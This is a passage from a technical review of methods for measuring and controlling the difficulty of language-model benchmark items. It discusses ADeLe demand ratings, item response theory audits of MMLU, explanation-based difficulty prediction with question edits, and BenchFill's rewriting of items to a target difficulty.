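On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings ranked items no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but their probabilities were more accurate, with an average error of about 1 percentage point compared with 4 for Llama. The ratings had a clearer advantage on benchmarks left out of training, where the error was 4 points compared with 12 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues think this is because general demands carry over to new material better than features of the text do.

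Even so, ranking on new benchmarks was much less accurate for some models than for others, with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The scales' lead over a single difficulty rating also shrank from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. Three numbers describing an item's familiarity, length and format predicted results on familiar tasks as well as that single rating did, so a test maker should probably keep all three constant when rewriting an item.

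### What a profile leaves open

To use ADeLe as a specification, a test maker would rate the old item and write a new one with the same profile. The profile fixes the fields of knowledge, the amount of reasoning and the approximate length, among other things. The 2026 supplement states that Zhou and colleagues did not explore using their ratings to design or generate items.

We can't tell from their prediction results how well this would work. Two items with identical ratings get the same predicted chance of success, so the AUROC among such items is always 0.5. The predictions can also be well calibrated when the items differ in difficulty. If a predictor gives ten items a 70% chance each and the model solves seven, its predictions are perfectly calibrated, even if those seven were trivial for the model and the other three impossible.

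The levels are also coarse. By the rule of thumb, moving up one level cuts the share of people who can answer from, say, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a shift of 2.3 logits. Even if the raters made no mistakes, the difficulties of items spread evenly within a level would have a standard deviation of 2.3/√12, or about 0.66 logits.

OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, suggests that a single level can cover just as wide a range of difficulty for a language model. In its easy half, most problems have a reasoning level of 3 and a fair number have 4. In its hard half, more have 4 and a few have 5, so the average rises by less than one level. But the score of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model falls from 61.8% on the easy half to 13.3% on the hard half, a drop of about 2.4 logits. Several other demands also rise slightly, so the reasoning levels may not account for the whole drop.

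The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because 5+ has no upper limit. A graduate exam question and an unsolved research problem could both get a 5+ for mathematics. Some of the 15 models already had abilities above 5 on some scales, and newer models are much stronger, so many of the items that are still hard for them are probably all at this level. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would spread the 5+ items over levels from 5 to 10+.

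The ratings also don't record how an item combines its demands. Suppose a geometry problem is rated level 3 for both spatial reasoning and algebra, and a solver has an independent 80% chance of managing each part. The solver's chance of success is 64% if the problem requires both parts, but 96% if either is enough. These two versions of the problem could have the same ratings but differ in difficulty by 2.6 logits.

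Another gap, as Zhou and colleagues note, is that two very similar phrasings would typically get the same levels even when a model answers them differently. The same is probably true of the variants of the toy problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, which have larger numbers but the same steps.

A direct test would be to take items with the same profile, estimate each one's difficulty from answers, and calculate how much the difficulties vary. This spread corresponds to σ, the leftover variation in Embretson's approach. If the spread were about 0.2 logits, the profile would be a good specification. If it were 0.9, the profile would be no more precise than Embretson's list of features for matrix problems.

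A first attempt could use the battery itself. To make a shorter version, Zhou and colleagues marked items whose profiles were nearly the same as those of ten others, then randomly dropped 90% of the marked items. The shorter version has 6,179 items, so they must have marked about 11,000.

With only 15 models, the standard error of each item's difficulty is at least 0.52 logits, but a test maker can subtract the error variance from the variance of the estimates, as with the GRE item families. If the estimates for one profile had a standard deviation of 1.0, the true standard deviation would be at most √(1.0 − 0.27), or about 0.86. However, existing items with the same profile often come from the same task, so they may be more alike than new items would be. Having several writers produce items for one profile and then calibrating those items would be more informative.

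### Does difficulty depend on who takes the test?

Zhou and colleagues object to estimating difficulty from a population's answers, at least for AI. They argue that this works for people because human populations are fairly stable, but new language models appear every few months, so researchers would have to redo the estimates each year. They cite two studies that looked for the basic abilities behind models' benchmark scores. One found three abilities, and the other, a few months later, found only one, most likely because it used different models. ADeLe instead derives an item's levels from its text and a model's abilities from that model's answers alone.

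The levels still depend on a population, because their tenfold steps refer to the share of people who could answer, though this share is estimated rather than measured. Turning a profile into a model's chance of success also requires answers from that model, and the same profile can mean different difficulties for different model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' results, but it was not among the ten most useful for the distilled DeepSeek models.

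A stronger argument for measured difficulty is that only answers can show whether a rating was right. GPT-4o and the human raters both gave a 3 for everyday knowledge to a question about which post the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. GPT-4o got it wrong, although the accompanying text listed his posts. They gave a 5 to a question about the best manual therapy for a cancer patient with back pain, and GPT-4o got it right. One model's answers to two questions prove little, but if most models also got the first wrong and the second right, the test maker would learn something about the questions' difficulty that the ratings didn't show.

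A wrong answer key makes a question very hard without adding to the knowledge or reasoning that a rater would see in the text. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. Earlier researchers had rechecked 5,984 of these questions and flagged 374 as erroneous. The flagged questions averaged 1.86 in difficulty, compared with −0.10 for the rest.

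The audit also shows how much item difficulty changes between generations of models. Paquin and Jain estimated difficulty separately from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, and from 606 more recent ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.832. If the difficulties had not changed, estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation to only 0.967.

Dividing one figure by the other gives a correlation of about 0.86 between the underlying difficulties. The early difficulties therefore explain about 74% of the variance in the recent ones, leaving a residual standard deviation about half the original. Some questions must have become easier relative to others, perhaps because they had leaked or because newer models had learned more mathematics. A general improvement in the models can't account for the unexplained variation, since an equal change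 in every item's difficulty wouldn't affect the correlation.

This supports Zhou and colleagues' complaint about old estimates. But how difficult questions were for the early models explained 69% of the variance in their difficulty for the recent ones, even without correcting for error, and the descriptions of the text that Paquin and Jain tried explained far less. Nine measures of a question's structure, such as sentence complexity and the density of names, explained about 3% of the variance in difficulty. A small language model that read the question and its options explained 13%, and knowing which of MMLU's 57 subjects a question belonged to explained 14%.

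Paquin and Jain tested only one small text model, which is too little to support their conclusion that no method could recover most of MMLU's difficulty from the text. GPT-4o's ratings might well do better. An old calibration can't help with a newly written item, but for an item that already has one, it is probably a better guide to current difficulty than these descriptions of its text.

### Items that work differently for different model families

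An item may not be equally difficult for every model, even at one point in time. Paquin and Jain tested for differential item functioning between families of models. They sorted the models into ten bands of ability and compared each family with the 319 Llama models in the same band. They graded each item's difference in difficulty as A, B or C, where A is negligible and B conventionally starts at about 0.43 logits.

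| Family compared with Llama | Items graded B or C |
|---|---|
| Solar | 44.9% |
| Mixtral | 42.9% |
| Yi | 30.2% |

In all three comparisons, such items were about 7 percentage points more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects. If a test maker replaced a question with one of equal difficulty for the Llama models, the new question could easily be harder or easier for Mixtral models.

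These shares may exaggerate how much families differ in general. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others, and the 1,000 in the audit come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. A family may therefore consist largely of variants of one or two base models, and these variants share gaps in knowledge. A question can then appear hard for the whole family because one base model never learned a particular fact.

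To keep difficulty fixed, the reference group doesn't have to be up to date, as long as the old and new items are tested on the same group. A test maker can store a varied panel of open-weight models and run new items through it years later, which is impossible with a class of schoolchildren. Models older than both sets of items can't have memorised either. The test maker would not have to redo the old estimates every year, but would occasionally need to add newer models to check that items equally hard for the original panel are also equally hard for the newer models.

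## Plain-language explanations of difficulty, tested by editing questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote ADeLe's 18 scales before they looked at how models answered. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, instead began by measuring how hard existing questions were. They had a language model suggest what the hard ones had in common and kept the suggestions that best predicted difficulty. They then edited questions so that they fit or no longer fit these explanations, and checked whether scores changed as predicted.

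### From answers to explanations

Cui and colleagues used the benchmarks GSM8K, BBH-structured and Winogrande. BBH-structured consists of six reasoning tasks from a benchmark called BBH, such as working out the order of objects from clues. Winogrande tests common sense by asking which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. The researchers estimated each question's b with the Rasch model, using existing records of answers from 5,000 language models on GSM8K and Winogrande and from 3,811 on BBH. With 5,000 test takers, the standard error of b can be as low as 0.03 logits, so sampling error hardly matters here.

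They divided the 1,319 GSM8K questions into 719 for finding explanations, 400 for selecting them and 200 for the final test. The procedure had four steps:

1. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro some hard and easy questions, with their answers and difficulties, and asked which properties could explain the gap. Some prompts contained 20 hard and 20 easy questions, and others contained five pairs whose members differed by at least 4 logits. This gave 376 candidate explanations.
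2. They merged near-duplicates, which left 233.
3. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, marked whether each question satisfied each explanation.
4. They ran a regression that drops unhelpful features on 100 random subsets of the 400 questions, and kept the 40 explanations that survived most often.

These are some of the explanations, with the average difference in b between the test questions that satisfied them and those that did not:

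| Benchmark | What makes the question hard | Share of questions | Difference, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Intermediate results feed into later calculations | 51% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | The solver has to derive a rate, not just apply one | 9% | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | The solver has to set up an equation | 4% | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | The reference answer is wrong | 1% | 3.7 |
| BBH | There are at least five things to put in order | 24% | 1.4 |
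| Winogrande | A chain of causes has an unstated step | 26% | 0.9 |

In the researchers' words, the solver "must derive a rate, ratio, or percentage rather than directly apply one". For example, a question might state that a printer prints 30 pages a minute and ask how many it prints in seven minutes. If the question instead states that the printer printed 120 pages in four minutes, the solver must first work out the rate.

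Cui and colleagues predict a new question's difficulty by adding up weights for the explanations it satisfies, as in the linear logistic test model. But a language model proposed the explanations, so experts did not have to list them by hand.

### How well the explanations predict new questions

The table compares the explanations with RoBERTa, a small language model that Cui and colleagues trained to predict difficulty directly from the text. The last column gives the typical error of the explanations in terms of a test taker's chance of success.

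| Benchmark | R², explanations | R², RoBERTa | Typical error, logits | A 50% chance becomes, if the item is that much harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.373 | 0.362 | 1.44 | 19% |
| BBH | 0.580 | 0.646 | 0.76 | 32% |
| Winogrande | 0.090 | −0.038 | 1.60 | 17% |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average difficulty for every question.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the explanations predict difficulty about as well as less transparent methods, and the table supports this. Knowing in words what makes a question hard is useful even if the prediction is no better. The explanations also contain some information that RoBERTa missed. Adding them to its predictions raised R² on GSM8K from 0.362 to 0.468, though the gain on BBH was only 0.008.

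An error of 1.44 logits is very large, however, for someone who has to regenerate items. Guessing the average difficulty for every GSM8K question would give an error of about 1.82, so the explanations reduce the error by only about a fifth. Embretson's features for matrix problems reduced the corresponding error by over a third, to 0.9.

A replacement question's difficulty could differ from the old one's by even more. Suppose a test maker writes a new question that satisfies the same explanations as the old one but otherwise has nothing in common with it. Each question's difficulty typically differs from the prediction by 1.44 logits. If these errors are independent, the typical gap between them is 1.44 × √2, or about 2.0 logits. A replacement that keeps the old question's structure should come closer, because it probably shares some of the features that the explanations leave out.

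On Winogrande, the explanations clearly leave out something that people can perceive. Human annotators who compared pairs of questions agreed with the measured order of difficulty 73.4% of the time. Cui and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to an R² of about 0.45, five times that of the explanations.

A sentence can also be too loose a specification. One of the 40 GSM8K explanations is that the question requires more than three distinct arithmetic operations. A rival method in the same study produced nearly the same sentence, with "mathematical" in place of "arithmetic". The judging model marked the first as true of 26% of the test questions and the second as true of 43.5%. A new item could therefore appear to match or miss the specification only because of how the judging model interpreted its wording. An item model avoids this problem because its slots and permitted values are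 explicit.

### When the answer key makes a question hard

Of the explanations in the GSM8K table, a wrong reference answer was associated with the largest difference in difficulty. Only two of the 200 test questions had one, but they were 3.7 logits harder than the rest on average. Erroneous questions were also unusually hard in Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU.

Errors of this kind are uncommon in GSM8K but not negligible. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a check of 1,000 GSM8K test problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that contradicts itself. Ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The solver has to find the number of cows in eight of them. With ten stalls the answer is 192, and with twenty it is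 176. The same paper reports that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K was larger than the error rate of leading models. Faults may therefore be one of the main things that make GSM8K questions "hard" for strong models.

A replacement that matched such a question's b would have to be either faulty too or much harder to solve. It makes sense to remove or correct faulty questions before using their difficulties as targets, and to recalibrate the corrected ones.

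The Rasch model can't identify questions with wrong keys, because it assumes that success always rises with ability. Few models match a wrong key, so the question gets a high difficulty (b). Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, distinguish these questions from hard ones by how success changes with ability. Stronger models match the key more often when it is correct, even on hard questions, and less often when it is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and ranked the questions by how much better the wrong-key pattern fitted. When they left aside questions with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 had wrong keys, as judged by a consensus of strong models.

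They also found that later benchmarks inherited errors from GSM8K, in some cases across many generated variants. One wrong answer key in a parent item can therefore give a whole item family a misleading difficulty.

### Making questions harder and easier on purpose

As Embretson pointed out, features tend to occur together in existing items, so an explanation may not name the real cause of an item's difficulty. Cui and colleagues therefore took 50 random test questions, edited them according to the explanations that could sensibly apply, and tested the edited questions on 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH. They left out Winogrande because its difficulty was so hard to predict.

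A language model removed or simplified the property in questions that had it, and added it to the others wherever this seemed natural. Two other language models then solved each new version from scratch and checked whether the edit had changed the intended property while keeping the general setting. The researchers used only the versions that both accepted.

One explanation was that a question "requires tracking and calculating values for four or more distinct entities or categories". In one question, before editing, Mishka buys three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each, three pairs of pants at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42, for a total of $243. The edited version adds three shirts at $15 each, which makes four categories and a total of $288.

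An edit in the other direction started from a question about four dogs that need to walk an average of 3 miles a day. The first three need 1, 4 and 3 miles, so the last needs 12 − 8 = 4. The editing model removed the third dog, leaving three. The last dog still needs 4 miles, since 9 − 5 = 4.

Re-estimating b would have required thousands of models, so Cui and colleagues report changes in average accuracy:

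| Edit | Number of edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.7% | −15.3 | 71% |
| GSM8K, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 | 92% |
| BBH, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 | 78% |
| BBH, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 | 85% |

These changes correspond to roughly 0.7 to 1.4 logits under the Rasch formula. Most individual models followed the pattern. On GSM8K, 14 of 17 did worse on the harder versions and 16 of 17 did better on the easier ones.

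### Other changes in the edited questions

Cui and colleagues conclude that the explanations identify causes of difficulty. This is hard to establish for any single explanation, as the clothing example shows. Besides a fourth category, the edit added a multiplication, an addition, two numbers and some text, any of which could make models fail more often.

The researchers compared each edited question only with its original. They had no control edit that changed about as much of the question but left the named feature alone, so they could not separate the feature's effect from the effect of the other changes.

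Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how misleading this comparison can be. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

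The size of the control edit also affects how many answers change. On two kinds of medical decision, a small Llama model changed 5% to 6% of its answers when Yang and colleagues paraphrased about 5% of the text, and 13% to 14% when they paraphrased 60%. They therefore match the control edit to the edit under study by the number of words changed.

A control would probably not have removed most of the effect that Cui and colleagues found. Their edits moved accuracy strongly in the predicted direction, whereas Yang and colleagues counted changed answers in either direction. Ordinary paraphrases also tend to lower scores slightly, so they can't easily explain gains of about 30 points. The evidence is weaker for the edits meant to make questions harder. In BenchDrift, recasting a problem as a program lowered accuracy by roughly 15 points, about as much as those edits did on GSM8K, even though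 the recasting wasn't supposed to change the difficulty.

Rewriting the question twice would be another control. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score the quality of text. In one example, they asked GPT-4o to change only whether a film review began with a vowel. It also corrected the typos, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had the typos corrected, so comparing them correctly showed no effect of the vowel.

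For the clothing question, the editing model would add the shirts and then remove them, and the researchers would compare those two versions. This would cancel out any general tidying of the text, but not the extra multiplication, which is added and removed along with the shirts. The method also assumes that the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, which is doubtful if adding a feature usually lengthens a question and removing one shortens it.

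The checks by two language models don't solve the problem either. *VoirDire* (2026) points out that a rewrite that passes its checks may still change more than the intended attribute. In this experiment, the checks may also have introduced a bias, because they removed unclear or unsolvable versions from the edited set, but the originals had not gone through the same checks. This would make the edited questions somewhat easier on average, which exaggerates the effect of the easier edits and understates the effect of the harder ones.

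The comparison has a similar weakness because the scores on the originals came from old records, while Cui and colleagues ran the models themselves on the edited versions. Differences in prompts or settings could have shifted all the new scores. One model, phi-1.5, improved from 13.5% to 19.9% on the harder GSM8K versions. The researchers suggest that such weak models were mostly guessing, but GSM8K answers are numbers, so guesses should rarely succeed.

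The main strength of editing in both directions is that a general shift can't explain why scores fell after one kind of edit and rose after the other. Such a shift could explain why the easier edits had twice as large an effect on GSM8K. If the new runs and the checks together had added 8 points to every edited question, the edits themselves would have changed accuracy by about −23 and +24 points. Rerunning the same models on the 50 originals would have removed the part of this uncertainty that comes from the old records.

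Regression to the mean is less of a concern here because the researchers sampled the questions at random and chose the direction of each edit from the question's yes-or-no marks. If they had picked the questions with the lowest scores and made them easier, many scores would have risen by chance alone. Questions marked as having a difficult feature may still have been hard for other reasons, such as an awkward phrase, and an editing model could have removed those too.

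The results are also limited in what they show about single questions, because the panel has only 17 models. Cui and colleagues note that, under the Rasch model, average accuracy over a fixed panel always moves in the opposite direction to difficulty b. This is true of expected accuracy, but observed accuracy also varies by chance. A change in one question's difficulty, estimated from 17 answers before the edit and 17 after, has a standard error of at least 0.7 logits. If one model switches between a right and a wrong answer, accuracy on that question moves by about 6 percentage points, which can be enough for the edit to count as a success. The 141 harder edits are also not independent tests, because they came from at most 50 questions.

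There is good evidence that these edits changed difficulty, but weaker evidence that each named feature caused the change by itself. A test maker who only wants harder questions may not care about the distinction, since adding a fourth item of clothing makes the question harder whatever the reason.

### Moving difficulty and holding it still

Keeping a question's difficulty fixed is more demanding than raising it. To raise it, the test maker needs only one feature that reliably adds difficulty, as long as other changes don't outweigh it. To keep b the same while changing the question, the test maker must ensure that all the changes together have almost no effect on it, including changes to features that nobody has listed. In the vocabulary of item models, the editing experiment tests whether certain features are radicals, but a test maker who regenerates items needs evidence that everything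 else is incidental.

Keeping difficulty fixed can require much more precision than raising it, as this invented example shows. Suppose edits meant to make questions harder raise b by 1 logit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the changes are normally distributed, 84% of the questions become harder. Now suppose rewrites meant to keep difficulty the same have no average effect but the same distribution around that average. Only 38% of them stay within half a logit of the original.

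The real spread may not be far from this. On GSM8K, 71% of the edits meant to make questions harder lowered accuracy, as predicted, and the average shift was about 0.7 logits. If the shifts are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.2 logits, partly because of chance in the small panel. Some of the rest must come from differences between the explanations, since the average effect ranged from −9 to −46 points depending on which explanation the edits followed. Neutral rewrites might therefore vary less, but the experiment doesn't directly show how much less.

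Knowing an edit's average effect accurately would still not be enough to give an item a particular difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a method that rewrites items towards an exact target difficulty, which is a stricter test of control than making them easier or harder as intended.

Cui and colleagues could use much the same procedure to test whether their explanations keep difficulty fixed. The editing model would rewrite each question's story, names and numbers while leaving all 40 yes-or-no marks unchanged. They would then give the old and new versions to the same large panel of models, under the same settings, and report how much the differences in b varied. These rewrites would also serve as the control missing from the experiment on harder and easier edits, if they changed about as much of the text as those edits did.

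## Writing to a target difficulty and measuring the result: BenchFill and BeTaL

The edits that Cui and colleagues made usually moved difficulty in the intended direction, but by widely varying amounts. A test maker who needs a question of a particular difficulty can ask a language model to write one. The test maker can also measure the difficulty of each new question, give the model the result and have it try again, but this takes far more work.

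### Asking for a hard question

A model that writes hard questions on request should presumably be able to recognise one. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested this on 1,443 multiple-choice reading and writing items from a college admissions test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1, the best of the large language models, gave the right label to 62% of the items in the test sample. This is how four models labelled the hard ones:

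| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The newer models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that can easily answer nearly every item can't identify what students struggle with. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as a weak student made it better at identifying hard items but worse at identifying easy ones. They also trained ConvBERT, a much smaller model, on 1,010 of the items. Its predictions agreed slightly better with the true levels than GPT-4.1's did, on an index that penalises large errors more than small ones.

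They warn that models which misjudge difficulty may not be able to write items at a chosen level, but this is an inference, since no model in the study wrote any items. GPT-5's labels were also more useful than the table suggests. Their rank correlation with the true levels was 0.46, so GPT-5 could partly tell harder items from easier ones, even though it rated nearly all the medium and hard items too low. A few reference items of known difficulty might correct that bias, although labelled examples in the prompt helped GPT-5 only a little in this study.

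Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, did have models write items. They asked for five levels, from simple recall (L1) to long chains of reasoning (L5), in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's minds. A panel of models then answered the items, and filters removed any that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or could not be scored:

| Level requested | Items written | Removed by the filters |
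|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,272 | 4% |
| L2 | 4,072 | 6% |
| L3 | 5,350 | 11% |
| L4 | 3,421 | 16% |
| L5 | 1,554 | 20% |

Asking for harder items therefore also produced more faulty ones. A wrong answer key makes an item look very hard, as it did in GSM8K and MMLU, so a test maker who checked only the success rate could mistake a faulty L5 item for a good one.

It is less clear whether the valid L5 items were harder. Zheng and colleagues list the correlation between requested and measured difficulty among their checks but give no figure for it. The panel's average success rate was between 81% and 86% for each of the six main models that wrote items, although 28% of the surviving items were supposed to be at L4 or L5. These averages are consistent with either good control of difficulty or none. For example, an overall rate of 83% could mean that the panel solved 83% of the items at every level,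 or that it solved 95% at the three lower levels and about 52% at the top two.

### BenchFill: rewriting until the measurement fits

BenchFill, the method in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, requests problems at a target difficulty and then measures how difficult they are. It is meant to fill gaps in a benchmark, which are stretches of the difficulty scale with no problems. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the widest gap covers 18% of the difficulty range. A model could improve on problems of that difficulty without its score changing much.

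Other rewriting methods have a less precise aim. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, rewarded a rewriting model for making mathematics problems harder than the originals but set no target difficulty.

BenchFill's developers first estimated the difficulty of the existing questions with the Rasch model, using the answers of 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They rescaled the results so that the easiest question in each benchmark has difficulty 0 and the hardest has 1. The search for a new item then runs as follows:

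1. The program sets a target halfway across the gap. Between neighbours at 0.50 and 0.60, the target is 0.55.
2. It picks the four items closest to the target as parents.
3. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each parent four times. Its prompt contains the parent, the target and up to 16 other items with their difficulties, some easier than the target and some harder.
4. GPT-5.4 checks the answer keys, and the program discards items with wrong ones.
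5. The 12 models answer every remaining item several times, and the program estimates its difficulty.
6. The new items join the pool of possible parents, and the next round begins. The search ends when an item comes within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds.

At least three human experts then check the closest item before it enters the benchmark.

The estimate in step 5 has to place the new item on the old scale. The program therefore keeps the 12 models' abilities at their earlier values and looks for the one difficulty that makes the new answers most probable:

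b̂ = the value of b that maximises Σ [c_j log σ(θ̂_j − b) + (K_j − c_j) log(1 − σ(θ̂_j − b))]

Here model j has ability θ̂_j and answered correctly c_j times in K_j attempts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so σ(θ̂_j − b) is the Rasch chance of success. For multiple-choice items the program also allows for guessing. Without guessing, the maximum is at the point where

Σ c_j = Σ K_j σ(θ̂_j − b)

In words, b̂ is the difficulty at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number.

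Suppose three models with abilities −1, 0 and 1 each answer an item ten times and get 12 answers right between them. At b = 0, the formula predicts 2.7 + 5.0 + 7.3 = 15 correct answers, so the item must be harder. At b = 0.5, it predicts 1.8 + 3.8 + 6.2 = 11.8, which is close to 12. The solution is b̂ ≈ 0.47.

Holding the models' abilities fixed keeps the new item from shifting the rest of the scale. But anything else that changes the models' answers, such as a different prompt format, then counts as part of the item's difficulty. BenchFill avoids this by running the models with the same settings as before.

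Only the total number of correct answers affects the estimate. If the weakest of the three models had been right seven times, the middle one four times and the strongest once, b̂ would still be 0.47, although that pattern would strongly suggest a wrong answer key. The separate checks on the keys are therefore essential. All 24 of BenchFill's final items passed the human review.

### How close the items came

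The developers filled three gaps in each of eight benchmarks. For comparison, they had the same language model write the same number of items from randomly chosen parents, with the target in the prompt but no reference items and no feedback. They then picked the item closest to the target in the same way. The table shows the average distance from the target on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Subject | Baseline | BenchFill |
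|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| AIME26 | Competition mathematics | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| AMC23 | Competition mathematics | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Gaokao2023en | Chinese exam mathematics, in English | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| BBH, three objects | Logic | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro | Biology | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.036 | 0.007 |
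| Average | | 0.048 | 0.005 |

BenchFill clearly finds items near the target more efficiently than the baseline. Its average distance of 0.005 from the target is weaker evidence of precision, because it largely follows from the stopping rule. If every search ends at the first item within 0.01 of its target, and the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the average is 0.005 however well the rewriting model judges difficulty. The number of attempts each search needs would reflect that skill.

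An appendix gives some evidence on that skill by comparing target and measured difficulties in the first round, before any feedback. Within most benchmarks, higher targets led to harder items on average, so the developers conclude that the rewriting model is sensitive to difficulty.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the program had already picked parents close to each target. A model that ignored the target and changed a few numbers would probably produce the same pattern, because versions of a hard problem tend to be hard. The baseline would be a better test, since its parents were random and only the prompt could steer the difficulty. Even when the best of all its attempts was chosen, it missed the target by an average of 0.048, which suggests that the prompt alone gives rather loose control. In the full method, the average distance from the target generally fell between the first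 and last rounds, so the measurements evidently helped.

### Why the winning item looks better than it is

A search can run for up to eight rounds of 16 items, or 128 candidates. The program estimates each candidate's difficulty with some error and keeps the one whose estimate is closest to the target. It may keep an item because the item's difficulty is right, or because the error happened to move the estimate close to the target.

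On IFEval, the 12 models answer each item four times, for 48 answers per item. Changing one of them from right to wrong raises b̂ by at least 0.083 logits. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers about six logits, that rise is 0.014 on the scale, twice the reported average deviation of 0.007.

The standard error with 48 answers is at least 2/√48, or 0.29 logits. Suppose the candidates' true difficulties vary around the target with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Among candidates whose estimates land exactly on the target, the true difficulties still have a standard deviation of

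√(0.5² × 0.29² / (0.5² + 0.29²)) = 0.25 logits

On a six-logit scale this is about 0.04, eight times the average deviation that BenchFill reports. Trying more candidates brings the best estimate closer to the target but does not reduce the 0.25. The figure falls to about 0.1 for the competition mathematics benchmarks, where 32 attempts per model give 384 answers.

Selection can also hide a bias. If the rewriting model tends to produce items that are 0.4 logits too easy, the selected item in this example will on average be 0.1 logits too easy, even though its estimated difficulty exactly matches the target.

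The fix is to run the 12 models on the winner again and report only the new estimate, but the paper gives no such estimate. The comparison with the baseline is still informative because both methods chose their winners in the same way, but 0.005 is not a reliable estimate of the true error.

Fresh runs of the same models would not show whether the match holds for other models. When the developers left out one of the 12 models and estimated all difficulties again, the old and new values had an average correlation of 0.993. That is very high for a whole benchmark, but it still implies that an item typically moves by about 12% of the spread in difficulties. If that spread is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, the move is 0.03, six times the reported deviation.

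One published example starts from a Gaokao problem with a difficulty of 0.864. In it, 6 black rooks and some white ones are placed on an 8 × 8 chessboard so that rooks attack only the other colour, and the task is to find the largest possible number of white rooks. BenchFill's version has 7 black rooks on a 9 × 9 board. Its target difficulty was 0.885 and its measured difficulty was 0.886. The measurement is based on 96 answers, so its standard error is at least 0.2 logits, or about 0.03 on a six-logit scale. The measured increase of 0.022 is smaller than that error, so we can't conclude that the rewrite made the problem harder.

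### The same difficulty but a different skill

BenchFill asks the rewriting model to keep the benchmark's format and style, but it selects items only by difficulty. In one AIME25 problem, two perpendicular diameters divide a disc into quadrants, and 25 more segments each join random points in two different quadrants. The solver has to find the expected number of regions, which means working through several cases because the chance that two segments cross depends on which quadrants they join.

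The new version has a single diameter and eight chords, each joining a random point on one half of the circle to a random point on the other. Every chord crosses the diameter, and any two chords cross each other with probability 1/2. With 28 pairs of chords, the expected number of regions is 1 + 9 + 8 + 14 = 32. Dropping most of the casework made this version easier, at 0.674 instead of 0.750, which brought it to its target. Its difficulty may be right for the gap, but it no longer tests quite the same thing.

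In another experiment, the developers trained three models further so that they would improve around a chosen gap, then checked whether the benchmark could detect the gain. It did so in all three cases when one BenchFill item was added to the 30 originals, but in none with the originals alone or with a baseline item added instead.

The published averages reveal how much the new item contributed. On AIME26, further training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 0.208 points on the 30 original problems and by 3.427 points on all 31. The success rate on the new problem must therefore have risen by

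31 × 3.427 − 30 × 0.208 = 100 points

The model failed that problem in all 32 attempts before the training and solved it every time afterwards. The same calculation gives rises of 72 and 84 points for the other two models.

Under the Rasch model, a gain in ability large enough to do this would also have raised the scores on many of the original problems, but those scores hardly changed. The training probably taught the models something specific to the new problem or to very similar problems. The experiment shows that an added item can detect progress that the original problems don't, but that progress seems to have been in a particular skill, which a position on the difficulty scale doesn't describe.

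### Using BenchFill to replace an item

BenchFill only adds items, and its developers did not test it as a way to replace leaked or retired ones. It could presumably replace them if the test maker set the target to the old item's difficulty, but three things would have to change.

When replacing a leaked question, the test maker should keep that question and its close relatives out of the prompt. Otherwise the program would choose the leaked question as a parent, because no other item is closer to the target difficulty, and a model that has memorised the question may still recognise the rewrite.

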